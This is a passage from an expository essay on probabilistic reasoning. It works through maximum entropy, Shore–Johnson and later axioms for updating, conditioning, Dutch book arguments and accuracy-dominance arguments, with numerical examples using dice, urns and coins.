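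The theorem also only partly settles how credences should change over time. It relates P(H | X) to P(H | E, X), the plausibilities of a hypothesis given two states of information, but it does not establish that a person who learns E should move from the first to the second, as conditioning requires. Jaynes treats this step as obvious because for him a plausibility depends only on the proposition and the information. Someone who thinks of credences as a person's changing opinions may want an argument for it. Conditioning also requires E to be a proposition within the system. If a person instead learns that the average roll of a die is 4.5, understood as a condition on the probabilities themselves, the product and sum rules do not determine which new probabilities to adopt. John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed axioms for such changes in 1980.

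## Deriving maximum entropy from rules for changing beliefs

Shore and Johnson argued in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that there is only one consistent rule for revising beliefs in response to a constraint, such as a fixed average. The rule is to choose the distribution that satisfies the constraint and is closest to the old one, as measured by relative entropy. If the old distribution is uniform, this is the same as Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy.

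### Entropy, relative entropy and a loaded die

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined it as

H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

where the sum runs over all the possibilities. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits, and a die that always lands on 5 has an entropy of zero.

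Relative entropy compares a new distribution p with a prior distribution q:

D(p, q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

D(p, q) is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because D(p, q) and D(q, p) usually differ. When q is uniform over n possibilities, D(p, q) equals log n − H(p), so the distribution closest to q is the one with the highest entropy.

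Suppose all we know about a six-sided die is that its average roll is 5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. Many distributions fit this average. The die might always land on 5, or it might land on 6 four times out of five and on 1 otherwise. The second distribution has an entropy of only 0.72 bits.

To find the distribution with the highest entropy, take a tiny amount of probability, 2ε, from face k and give ε to each of the faces on either side of it in number. The probabilities still sum to 1 and the average is still 5. The entropy changes by approximately

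ε × [2 log p(k) − log p(k−1) − log p(k+1)]

If this is positive, the shift increases the entropy, and if it is negative, the opposite shift does. At the maximum it must be zero, which means that p(k)² = p(k−1) × p(k+1). Each face is therefore more probable than the one before it by the same factor. The factor that makes the average 5 is about 1.88, and the probabilities of the faces from 1 to 6 are

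0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255, 0.478

This distribution has an entropy of 1.97 bits. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, give the general solution, which uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for maximizing a function under constraints. If f is the quantity whose average we know, then

p(i) = exp[−λ f(i)] / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and λ (about −0.63 for the die) takes the value that gives the right average. If the prior q is not uniform, the numerator becomes q(i) × exp[−λ f(i)].

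Jaynes proposed the principle in 1957 for problems in physics, where we may know the average energy of a system without knowing which of its many microscopic states it is in. Maximizing entropy with that average fixed gives probabilities that fall exponentially as energy rises, which is the distribution physicists already used for systems at a given temperature. Jaynes concluded that statistical mechanics is a theory of inference from incomplete information.

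The usual justification for maximum entropy is that the distribution it picks implies no more than we know. This assumes that entropy is the right measure of how much a distribution implies. Another measure of spread is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is smallest when the distribution is uniform. Minimizing it for a die with an average of 5 gives the faces 1 to 6 probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This answer also fits the information, but it treats 1 and 2 as impossible, which the information doesn't imply. To choose between it and the maximum entropy answer, we need a reason to prefer one measure. Shore and Johnson looked for that reason in how beliefs should change.

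### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Shore and Johnson considered rules that choose a new distribution by minimizing some function of it and the prior. Their axioms extend Jaynes's requirement that different ways of solving a problem should give the same result.

The uniqueness axiom requires the rule to give a single answer. A rule that assigns probability to as few faces as possible fails, because for an average of 4.5 it allows eight different pairs of faces. Maximum entropy also fails if the information can take any form. Suppose we learn that the average is either 2 or 5. The maximum-entropy distribution for an average of 2 is the mirror image of the one for 5, so their entropies are equal and the rule gives two answers. The theorem therefore covers only constraints that, if they allow two distributions, also allow any mixture of them. A fixed average meets this condition.

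The axiom of invariance requires that the answer not depend on the coordinates we use to describe the problem. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 2 centimetres, our prior is uniform over side length, and we learn that 80 per cent of the cubes have sides under 1.5. Minimizing relative entropy gives a probability of 0.32 that a cube's side is under 1.2. Someone who works with volumes and converts the prior correctly gets the same result, but someone who maximizes the entropy of the distribution over volumes without using the prior gets about 0.25. The rule for continuous quantities therefore has to refer to a prior.

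The system independence axiom requires that we get the same answer whether we treat separate systems individually or together. Suppose a red die has an average of 5 and we know nothing about a blue die. We can find a distribution for each die, or a single distribution over the 36 pairs of results. Relative entropy gives the same probabilities both ways, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For example, the probability of a double six is 0.478 × 1/6, or about 0.08.

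Subset independence requires that, when a system's possibilities fall into separate groups, we get the same distribution within a group whether we revise it on its own or as part of the whole. For example, if we start with a fair die and learn that 80 per cent of its odd rolls are 5s, this gives us no reason to change the relative probabilities of 2, 4 and 6. The axiom does not require the total probability of an odd roll to stay at 1/2. Updating by relative entropy lowers it, and this effect gives rise to the Judy Benjamin problem.

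Shore and Johnson concluded that relative entropy is the only function that satisfies all four axioms, apart from functions that always give the same answers as it does. As with Cox's theorem, the function is unique only up to rescaling. Others derived the same rule from different starting points. *Common sense and maximum entropy* (Paris, 1998) reports that Paris and Alena Vencovská showed in 1990 that maximum entropy is the only method of inference that obeys certain common-sense principles. The paper then argues that a single principle is enough, but only in a "rather narrow context".

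### The family that Uffink found

The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink reviewed these arguments and rejected the claim of uniqueness. Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, concludes that the proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The reasonable part of the axioms allows a whole family of rules. For a uniform prior, each maximizes

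U(p) = [Σ p(i)^q]^(1/(1−q))

for some positive number q. As q approaches 1, the rule becomes ordinary maximum entropy. When q is 2, it minimizes the sum of squares. The rules are equivalent to maximizing what mathematicians call Rényi entropies.

The dispute is over system independence. If two coins each have a probability of 0.7 of landing heads, and nothing is known about any connection between them, maximum entropy gives two heads a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The sum of squares gives two heads 0.45, each mixed result 0.25 and two tails 0.05. Each coin still lands heads with probability 0.7, but the results are correlated. The probability of heads on the second coin is about 0.64 if the first lands heads and about 0.83 if it lands tails.

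Suppose we know that the coins are independent, so we consider only distributions in which the probabilities multiply. For these, the sum of squares for the pair equals the sum for one coin times the sum for the other. Minimizing the joint sum therefore gives the same answer as minimizing the two sums separately, and the same is true of every other rule in Uffink's family. The family thus satisfies the axiom if the axiom covers only systems known to be independent, but not if it also requires the rule to produce independence whenever the prior and the constraints contain no connection between the systems.

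Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, confirmed Uffink's result and traced the disagreement to a step in the original proof. Shore and Johnson assumed that independent priors and independent constraints must lead to a distribution in which the probabilities multiply. Jizba and Korbel argue that this goes beyond their stated axiom, because having no information about a connection is not the same as knowing there is none. If we add the stronger requirement, only Shannon's entropy remains. Even without it, the axioms exclude many of the entropies that physicists have proposed.

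Some researchers think the stronger requirement is wrong for certain systems. Ferro and colleagues show that this requirement implies that the number of typical configurations grows exponentially with the size of a system. Coins behave like this, since ten of them have 2^10 possible results and twenty have 2^20. But a row of magnets that must all point the same way has only two configurations, however long it is. Ferro and colleagues recommend the wider family for strongly correlated systems. However, someone who knows how the magnets are linked can include this in the prior or the constraints, and ordinary maximum entropy will then account for it. Choosing another q instead adds correlations of a particular mathematical form, whether or not they match the real ones.

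Jizba and Korbel's own example is a pair of quantum particles. Experimenters measure a scaled average, b, that bears on whether the particles are entangled, meaning that the pair's state can't be reduced to separate states of the two particles. When b is between about 0.41 and 0.5, ordinary maximum entropy yields an entangled state even though an unentangled one fits the data. This is a real drawback for anyone who wants to rely on entanglement only when the data require it, and the rules with q of at least 2 avoid it. The example is weaker evidence about system independence, because the measured quantity involves both particles and so the constraint already connects them.

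*Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) argues against using this family for inference, and *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* (2019) replies that Rényi entropy is compatible with Shore and Johnson's axioms. The two-coin example shows how both can be partly right. The sum of squares satisfies the weaker reading of the axiom but still introduces a correlation that no one reported.

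In *Updating Probabilities* (2006), Caticha and Giffin defend relative entropy without assuming the stronger requirement. They accept that the weaker one leaves a family of rules. They argue that q cannot depend on the person, because two people with the same prior and information should reach the same conclusion, so it can only depend on the system. But suppose a system on Earth and another in a distant galaxy have different values of q. A joint inference about both uses a single value, so the joint and separate answers agree only if that value matches both systems. Every system must therefore have the same q.

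Caticha and Giffin use experience to find the value of q. Statistical mechanics uses q = 1, and they say it works without known exceptions for systems in or near thermal equilibrium. The argument gives a good reason to prefer relative entropy, but its last step relies on the success of a scientific theory and not on consistency alone. Jizba and Korbel would also dispute the evidence, since they think strongly correlated systems require other values.

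### Floors, rooms and rents

In *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) try to close the gap that Uffink found. They start from the principle that a method should give the same answer to every equivalent formulation of a problem. They illustrate this with the task of inferring how many people are in each room of a building whose three floors have four, three and two rooms.

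Suppose we learn that the first floor has five people and, separately, that the other two floors together have between seven and twelve. If we learn instead that the first floor has seven people, our conclusions about the other floors should stay the same. If we have information only about the floor totals, our conclusions about the floors should be the same as if no one had mentioned rooms. We should also divide a floor's total among its rooms in the same proportions whatever the total is, because the total contains no information about the division. These fixed proportions serve as the prior.

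Trésor and colleagues prove that a method meets these requirements only if it minimizes an f-divergence from the prior, which has the form

Σ p(i) × f[q(i) / p(i)]

where f is any continuous, strictly convex function, meaning one whose graph always curves upwards. Relative entropy is the case in which f is minus the logarithm. The proof also assumes that the method ranks all the possible answers and that the ranking changes smoothly with the numbers.

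Two further requirements narrow the choice. To illustrate one, suppose we know that the first room on the second floor holds twice as many people as the other two rooms combined, and that the floor holds between seven and twelve people. If we later learn that the floor holds fourteen, the proportions we infer among the rooms should not change. This restricts f to powers and the logarithm. With a uniform prior, the remaining methods are those in Uffink's family.

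The last requirement extends this from numbers of people to weighted totals, such as rent. If each room has a fixed rent per occupant, learning a floor's total rent should not change what we infer about how the rent divides between its rooms. The number of people is not fixed, so a higher rent can mean more people in the same proportions. When several weighted totals are fixed at once, the answer must not depend on which one we use to define the proportions. Only relative entropy meets all the requirements.

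A supporter of another q has no obvious reason to accept a principle about rents. But Trésor and colleagues point out that the principle implies a condition called transitivity, which the mathematician Imre Csiszár had used in his own derivation. To see why transitivity is attractive, suppose we learn that the die's average is 5, revise our distribution, and then learn that the probability of a six is 1/2. Our final distribution should be the same as if we had learned both facts at once.

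Relative entropy gives the same result whether the two facts are imposed together or the average is imposed first. After the first revision, the logarithm of each probability differs from the logarithm of its prior by a constant plus a multiple of the number on the face. For every distribution with an average of 5, relative entropy to the revised distribution therefore differs from relative entropy to the original prior by the same constant, so the same distribution is closest to both. With the sum of squares, the result depends on the order. Imposing both facts at once gives the faces probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.5. Imposing the average first assigns zero probability to a 2, and the version of the rule for non-uniform priors cannot raise a probability from zero.

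Someone who uses the sum of squares could avoid this by going back to the uniform distribution each time and imposing all the constraints together. The rule would then still assign probabilities, but it would no longer revise one distribution into another. For anyone who wants to use each posterior as the next prior, the 2026 theorem supports relative entropy more strongly than Shore and Johnson's axioms did. The theorem still depends on the last two requirements, which are claims about what information is relevant to what, not just redescriptions of the same problem.

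The theorem also distinguishes minimum relative entropy from maximum entropy. Its requirements allow any prior. The method becomes maximum entropy only when the prior is uniform, which follows if we also require that swapping the names of the rooms makes no difference. Trésor and colleagues identify this extra requirement with the principle of indifference and call it a definite commitment rather than a neutral choice among priors.

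### Conditioning as a special case

Learning that E is true can itself be a constraint, namely that E has probability 1. Any distribution p that meets it gives zero probability to everything outside E. For such a distribution,

D(p, q) = D(p, q given E) − log q(E)

where "q given E" is the prior conditioned on E. The last term does not depend on p, so the minimum is where p equals the prior conditioned on E. Minimizing relative entropy therefore gives the same result as conditioning.

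In the urn example, conditioning on the violet draw gives a distribution whose relative entropy from the prior is 1 bit. The person who instead raised their credence in the mostly-violet hypothesis to 9/10 moved further from the prior than necessary. If they split that credence equally between the two remaining possibilities under the hypothesis, the relative entropy is about 1.22 bits. The rule of staying as close as possible to the prior therefore rules out this jump, which the axioms alone allow.

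Caticha and Giffin derive conditioning by minimizing relative entropy over combinations of hypotheses and data, and credit the result to earlier work by P. M. Williams.

The same derivation covers uncertain evidence. Suppose the light is poor, and the person who looks at the ball is only 80 per cent sure that it is violet. Minimizing relative entropy keeps the old conditional credences and averages them, with weights of 0.8 for violet and 0.2 for not violet. The credence in the mostly-violet hypothesis becomes 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.6. Philosophers call this way of updating Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey.

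However, some rivals to relative entropy also lead to conditioning. Trésor and colleagues prove that, given their requirements about separate regions and the prior, a method agrees with conditioning if and only if it minimizes an f-divergence. The sum of squares also gives each remaining possibility in the urn a probability of 1/3. The rules in Uffink's family therefore agree when the information is that an event has occurred, and they agree on Jeffrey's rule too. They disagree when the information is something like the average roll of a die.

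### Two lists of requirements

Cox's theorem and Shore and Johnson's theorem each use consistency to single out one method, but their requirements and inputs differ. Cox's requirements concern the plausibility of propositions given other propositions. Shore and Johnson start with probabilities, without asking whether credences must be probabilities, and their inputs are conditions on those probabilities, such as a fixed average. Neither set of requirements implies the other. For example, a person can obey the product and sum rules at every moment and still respond to a fixed average by minimizing the sum of squares instead of maximizing entropy.

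When the input is only that an event has occurred, the two methods agree, so a Bayesian can use conditioning for propositions and relative entropy for constraints. Difficulties arise when the same information can take either form. For example, the average of 5 might come from a report on a thousand rolls. We could condition on that report, since it is a proposition, or turn it into a constraint by setting the expected value of a roll equal to the reported average.

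These approaches can give very different answers. Suppose we are certain that the die is fair and its rolls are independent. Conditioning on the report leaves the probability of a six on the next roll at 1/6, since we must treat the high average as a coincidence. Imposing the average as a constraint gives 0.478. But for a roll chosen at random from the thousand recorded ones, conditioning also gives approximately 0.478.

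In a later paper, *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996), Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for the usual way of turning data into constraints unsatisfactory. He also concludes that how data are turned into constraints is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning, a question Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had raised with a theorem.

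## Arguments from betting losses and inaccuracy

Someone can reject one of Cox's requirements, or one of Shore and Johnson's, without contradicting themselves. Another group of arguments is meant to show that doing so is harmful anyway. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of probability as personal belief in the 1920s and 1930s, measured the harm by the money lost on bets, while more recent philosophers have measured it by how far the person's beliefs are from the truth.

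### Sure loss at one time

Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain will pay $1.20 for two bets that together return $1, and so lose $0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, they would instead sell the two bets to a bookmaker for $0.80 and pay out $1. The argument therefore assumes that a person will buy or sell a bet at the price that matches their credence.

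The same thing can happen with three bets. In an example from Skyrms's *Coherence*, a bookmaker puts a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins a race, one ounce on the same contract for Molly, and four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. Anyone can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces, sell the bookmaker the combined one for four, and keep the difference, because the payouts cancel.

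The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if a person's betting prices violate any of the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices obeying the axioms never allow a sure loss from a finite number of bets. Each bet at such prices has an expected value of zero, so any finite collection of them does too, whereas a collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value. Without the converse, people might have nothing to gain from obeying the axioms.

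The restriction to finitely many bets matters in a lottery with infinitely many tickets, exactly one of which will win. A person who considers all the tickets equally likely must have a credence of zero in each, since any larger credence, added up over enough tickets, would exceed 1. This person would give away a $1 bet on every ticket, and would be sure to owe $1 on the winning one. De Finetti nevertheless thought that such credences were permissible, so not everyone who uses sure-loss arguments thinks that every sure loss reveals a mistake.

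The size of the loss is also a measure of how incoherent someone is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses the profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar of total stake, which is $0.10 for credences of 0.6 and 0.6.

### Whether betting prices measure belief

A person can avoid losing money by refusing to bet. They might also meet a bookmaker who offers to buy the bets from them instead of selling them. The philosopher Alan Hájek observed that any credences that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 could sell both bets for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1. Hájek's remedy is to let people accept bets that look better than fair, as well as those that look exactly fair. A coherent person can then also take a sure gain if someone offers it, so the possibility of a gain no longer counts in favour of incoherence.

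Ramsey's remarks suggest a better answer. He wrote that people who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how someone described their options. Skyrms takes this to be the real defect and the bookmaker to be a dramatic device. Holding both bets on the weather is the same as holding $1, because one of them always pays. The person values this dollar at $1.20 when it comes as two bets and at $1 when it comes as cash. These valuations conflict even if the person never meets a bookmaker.

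This diagnosis assumes that a pair of bets is worth the sum of what each is worth separately, which critics call the package principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus home. They might gladly risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to risk $4 on both. These preferences are not irrational and do not reveal anything odd about the person's credences.

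Skyrms replies that the bets should pay in utility, a measure of how much the person values an outcome, which already takes the bus fare into account. Utilities then add by definition. On this view, treating the bus fare as a counterexample is like thinking that arithmetic fails because a quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts of liquid. The reply works, but, as Skyrms acknowledges, it makes the argument depend on a theory of rational preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the remaining defect is in how a person's credences and preferences work together. Someone whose credences had no connection with their choices would not have this defect.

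Credences in necessary truths are a harder case. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture that is in fact a logical truth. The mathematician will sell for $0.50 a bet that is certain to pay $1. The axioms require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, but 0.5 may better reflect the mathematician's evidence. The usual response is that coherence is an ideal for reasoners without logical limitations, but this makes it less clear what is wrong with an ordinary person who is incoherent.

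The argument also assumes a single price for buying and selling. Suppose a person has imprecise credences, ranging from 0.2 to 0.6 that a violet ball will be drawn and from 0.4 to 0.8 that one won't. If they buy bets at the bottom of each range and sell at the top, they will pay at most $0.60 for both bets and sell both for at least $1.40. The pair always pays $1, so no one can guarantee them a loss. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of a statistical method that uses such ranges, makes the general point that imprecise probabilities avoid sure loss if they meet mild conditions. The betting argument therefore excludes credences of 0.6 and 0.6 used as prices for both buying and selling, but it does not require anyone to have one exact credence in each proposition.

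### Sure loss across time

Suppose the person at the urn moves from 1/2 to 9/10 after a violet draw, where conditioning gives 2/3. This person's credences are coherent both before and after the draw, but David Lewis found a way to make them lose money too. Paul Teller reported the argument in 1973.

Suppose the person has decided in advance to adopt a credence of 9/10 that the urn is mostly violet if the ball is violet, perhaps because they give extra credence to hypotheses that explain the evidence well. Before the draw, a bookmaker buys a bet from them that pays $60 if the urn is mostly violet. If the ball is green, the bet is cancelled and the person refunds the price. Their current credence that the urn is mostly violet, given a violet draw, is 2/3, so they sell the bet for $40.

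If the ball is violet, the bookmaker offers to sell the same bet back. The person's credence is now 9/10, so they pay $54 for it. The two payouts cancel, and the person has lost $14. If the ball is green, they have lost nothing so far. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker also sells them, before the draw, a $7 bet that pays $14 if the ball is violet. The person considers this price fair because their credence in violet is 1/2.

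| | Ball is violet | Ball is green |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the conditional bet | +$40 | $0 after the refund |
| Purchase of the same bet after the draw | −$54 | no purchase |
| Side bet on violet | +$7 | −$7 |
| Total | −$7 | −$7 |

If the person planned to move to a credence below 2/3, the bookmaker would sell them the conditional bet before the draw and buy it back more cheaply if a violet ball was drawn. The side bet would still pay the person if the ball is violet. Skyrms attributes the loss to having two prices for one conditional bet, $40 directly and $54 by way of the plan. In 1987, Skyrms also proved a converse, that people who plan to condition avoid this kind of loss. Brad Armendt had already constructed similar bets against anyone whose plan conflicts with Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence.

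The argument applies only to people who plan in advance how they will change their credence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has to choose sides before the draw, and so must know whether the person's credence will end up above or below 2/3. If someone has no plan and simply finds their credence at 9/10 after seeing the ball, no strategy available to the bookmaker at the start would have guaranteed them a loss.

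The person must also know in advance what the possible pieces of evidence are, and that they will learn exactly one of them. A list of such possibilities is called a partition. If a friend looks at the ball and speaks only when it is violet, the friend's silence is also evidence, so the list and the plan must both include it.

The 2/3 comes from the person's own likelihoods, which are taken as given in the argument. Someone who thought that balls of the majority colour usually lay on top might give a violet draw a likelihood of 0.9 under the mostly-violet hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, and would then reach 9/10 by conditioning. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit against someone who followed this plan, even if the balls were in fact thoroughly mixed.

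Some philosophers distrust all arguments of this form because the arguments also support a principle that seems false. Under this principle, called Reflection, your credence in a proposition now, supposing that your future credence in it will be r, should be r. People who violate Reflection are open to a sure loss from bets made at different times. But William Talbott imagines someone who remembers eating spaghetti last night and who eats it about one night in ten. In a year they will have forgotten the meal, and their credence that they ate spaghetti on that date will be about 0.1. This is obviously no reason for them to lower their credence to 0.1 today.

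R. A. Briggs tried to separate sure losses that reveal inconsistency, such as those from violating conditioning, from those that reveal reasonable doubt about one's future opinions. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects Briggs's test because it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. But Lewis's argument may not need a general test, because the person at the urn expects to see the ball clearly and remember everything, and approves of the rule that loses them money.

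In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) argues that conditioning looks bad by the standards we naturally apply to plans, although being disposed to condition is good. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest share of starting wealth that an opponent can be sure of taking from a bettor by offering bets, and shows that this share is zero exactly when the bettor's updating procedure is coherent.

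### Accuracy dominance

The philosopher James Joyce thought that betting losses were the wrong kind of reason to obey the probability axioms, because they show at most that incoherent credences are imprudent, not that they represent the world badly. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), he proposed instead that people should aim for credences that are close to the truth, meaning high in true propositions and low in false ones.

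One way to measure inaccuracy is to count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the squared differences between these values and the person's credences. If it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)², or 0.52, and they score the same if it doesn't. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50 whether or not it rains. They are always less inaccurate than the original pair, so they accuracy-dominate it.

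If someone's credences x in rain and y in no rain do not add up to 1, another pair of credences is more accurate whether or not it rains. Let k be half the amount by which their sum exceeds 1, so that x + y = 1 + 2k. Subtracting k from each credence makes them coherent and lowers the total squared error by 2k² in both cases. In Joyce's example, a person has credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, so k is −0.1. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 reduces the total from 0.20 to 0.18 if the proposition is true, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it is false.

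De Finetti had already proved the result for squared error, but he presented it as a fact about a game with money penalties. The two kinds of argument are closely related. If each bet's stake is at most $1, the largest sure loss for credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is $0.20, and the smallest total change that makes them coherent is also 0.20. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) notes that De Bona and Finger proved a general version of this equality in 2015.

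### Strictly proper scoring rules

Squared error is one example of a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty to a credence once we know whether the proposition is true. A scoring rule is strictly proper if people always expect the lowest penalty from reporting the credence they actually have. In symbols, let s(1, x) be the penalty for a credence of x in a true proposition and s(0, x) the penalty for the same credence in a false one. The rule is strictly proper if, for every p between 0 and 1,

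p × s(1, x) + (1 − p) × s(0, x)

is lowest when x equals p, and only then.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a person with a credence of 0.6. Under squared error, they expect a penalty of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.2425 if they report 0.65. Under absolute error, which does not square the difference, they expect a penalty of 0.48 if they report 0.6 and 0.47 if they report 0.65. They would do best by reporting 1, with an expected penalty of 0.40, so absolute error is not strictly proper.

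Predd and colleagues prove that the dominance result holds for every continuous strictly proper rule. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible case. No alternative to a coherent set does at least as well in every case.

The proof uses geometry. Written as a pair, the truth values of "rain" and "no rain" can only be (1, 0) or (0, 1). The coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these pairs, which form the line between the two points. Each strictly proper rule defines a kind of distance, and the distance for the logarithmic rule is based on relative entropy. The point on the line nearest to an incoherent pair of credences is closer to both ends than the incoherent pair is. The other half of the theorem follows from propriety. A coherent person expects their own credences to have a lower penalty than any alternative,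 which would be impossible if some alternative did at least as well in every case.

### The charge of circularity

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that the choice of scoring rule assumes the conclusion. Squaring the differences is only one way to penalize them, and with three or more possible outcomes, no other power favours coherent credences.

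Suppose three horses are running and a person has the same credence in each. If we cube the differences, credences of 1/3 score about 0.370 whichever horse wins, but credences of 0.41, which add up to 1.23, score about 0.343. If we use absolute differences, credences of 0 score 1, while credences of 1/3 score 1.33. The result fails even for a power of 1.99 or 2.01, though the lower-scoring credences then add up to almost 1.

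A defender will answer that these other rules are not strictly proper, but Norton objects that strictly proper rules were designed for a different purpose. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the squared-error score in 1950 to stop forecasters from shading their reports, and he assumed that the forecasts were probabilities. Strict propriety is also very restrictive, because the penalty for false propositions determines the penalty for true ones, apart from a constant. If the penalty for a credence of x in a falsehood is x³, the penalty for a credence of x in a truth has to be 1/2 − 3x²/2 + x³, not the more obvious (1 − x)³.

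Joyce defended strict propriety in 2009. It is strange to hold one set of credences while expecting another to be more accurate, and some coherent credences are clearly right, such as 1/6 for each face of a die known to be fair. A good measure of accuracy should therefore not give people a reason to abandon such credences. Cubed error fails this test, because someone who knows that the three horses have equal chances would expect to gain accuracy by moving from 1/3 to 0.41 for each horse.

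Norton asks why only probabilities should have this protection. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew had raised the same question about a related condition. In the theory of belief functions, for instance, a person without evidence can assign zero to every horse, but a strictly proper scoring rule penalizes this. Norton expects every defence to fail in a similar way, because a valid proof that credences must be probabilities needs premises at least as strong as that conclusion.

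That last point is true of every valid argument, so the question is whether someone who is undecided could accept the premises. Joyce's premise is that coherent credences are sometimes right, and the theorem then shows that incoherent ones never are. This is a substantive inference for anyone who thinks that credences should match known chances, but it has less force against users of belief functions. When they assign zero to a horse, they mean that they have no evidence that it will win, not that it will probably lose, so they can deny that the distance from zero to the truth measures how good their assignment is.

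Norton also criticizes adding up separate errors. Five errors of 0.1 have the same total as four of 0.01 and one of 0.46, but it is not obvious that the two sets are equally bad. Later work has largely answered this objection. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for domination results for proper scoring rules* reports that Nielsen and Pruss found proofs of the dominance theorem that do not assume additive scores, although the proofs still require the scoring rule to be proper and continuous.

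### The accuracy of updating plans

Joyce's 1998 paper sets conditioning aside, but Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended its approach to conditioning in 2006 by asking which updating plan a person should expect to be most accurate. Before drawing from the urn, the person's credence in the mostly-violet hypothesis given a violet draw is 2/3. Given that credence, the expected squared error on this hypothesis after a violet draw is 0.22 for a plan to move to 2/3 and 0.28 for a plan to move to 9/10. Conditioning always has the lowest expected error when the error measure is strictly proper.

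But the plan to move to 9/10 could still turn out better, since 9/10 is closer to the truth if the urn is mostly violet. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, point out that taking a bad gamble may be unreasonable without being inconsistent. Some decision theorists also reject the rule of minimizing expected error, because they think it can be rational to give more weight to the worst outcomes. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore give a dominance argument, which scores the prior and the plan together.

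Suppose, for example, that a person's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.5. They are about to toss a coin, which they know has nothing to do with the weather, and they plan to raise their credence in rain to 0.6 whichever way it lands. Their squared errors about rain before and after the toss will add up to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 if it rains and 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 if it doesn't. Someone whose credence is 0.55 both before and after the toss will have a lower total in either case, 0.405 if it rains and 0.605 if it doesn't.

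Pettigrew and Briggs prove that for any prior paired with a plan that departs from conditioning, some coherent prior paired with a plan to condition on it has a lower total error in every possible case. Nothing dominates a coherent prior and a plan to condition on it in this way. The proof assumes a continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, a known partition of evidence, and a total that adds the errors before and after the evidence arrives, possibly with different weights.

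In the coin case, the dominating combination starts with a prior of 0.55, not 0.5. The theorem therefore shows that the prior and the plan should fit each other, but not that someone who was at 0.5 yesterday must stay there today. Pettigrew and Briggs compare this to buying cinema tickets in the morning and selling them at a small loss in the afternoon. Not buying them would have been better whatever happened, but a person who has changed their mind may still be right to sell. A sceptic can also say that only accuracy at each moment matters, and Pettigrew and Briggs admit they are not sure how to settle that dispute.

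### Choosing among coherent credences

Arguments from betting losses and accuracy dominance cannot show that one coherent person's credences are better than another's. Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain have an inaccuracy score of 0.50 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.02 if it rains and 1.62 if it doesn't. Which pair is more accurate depends on whether it rains, and a bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from either. The same is true of two people who start with priors of 1/2 and 1/10 in the mostly-violet hypothesis and both plan to condition.

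The arguments do not determine which coherent credences an incoherent person should adopt. Under squared error, the coherent pairs that dominate Joyce's 0.6 and 0.2 are those with a first credence between about 0.684 and 0.707. But if the person's evidence supports the 0.6 and not the 0.2, they should move to 0.6 and 0.4, which is less accurate than their original pair if the first proposition is true.

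The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* considers critics who think that credences should be proportional to the evidence, and responds that accuracy can also support more demanding principles, such as indifference. These arguments need more than dominance. Pettigrew's argument for indifference, for example, relies on the rule that people without evidence should minimize their worst possible error. This rule favours credences of 0.5 and 0.5, whose worst score is 0.50, over 0.9 and 0.1, whose worst score is 1.62. Someone willing to risk a larger error for the chance of a smaller one can reject the rule and remain coherent.

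## Problems where maximum entropy and conditioning disagree

A person who learns that a die has landed on an odd number can condition on this by dropping the faces 2, 4 and 6. Learning that the average roll is 5 does not give them a set of faces (an event) to condition on, because any single roll is compatible with that average.

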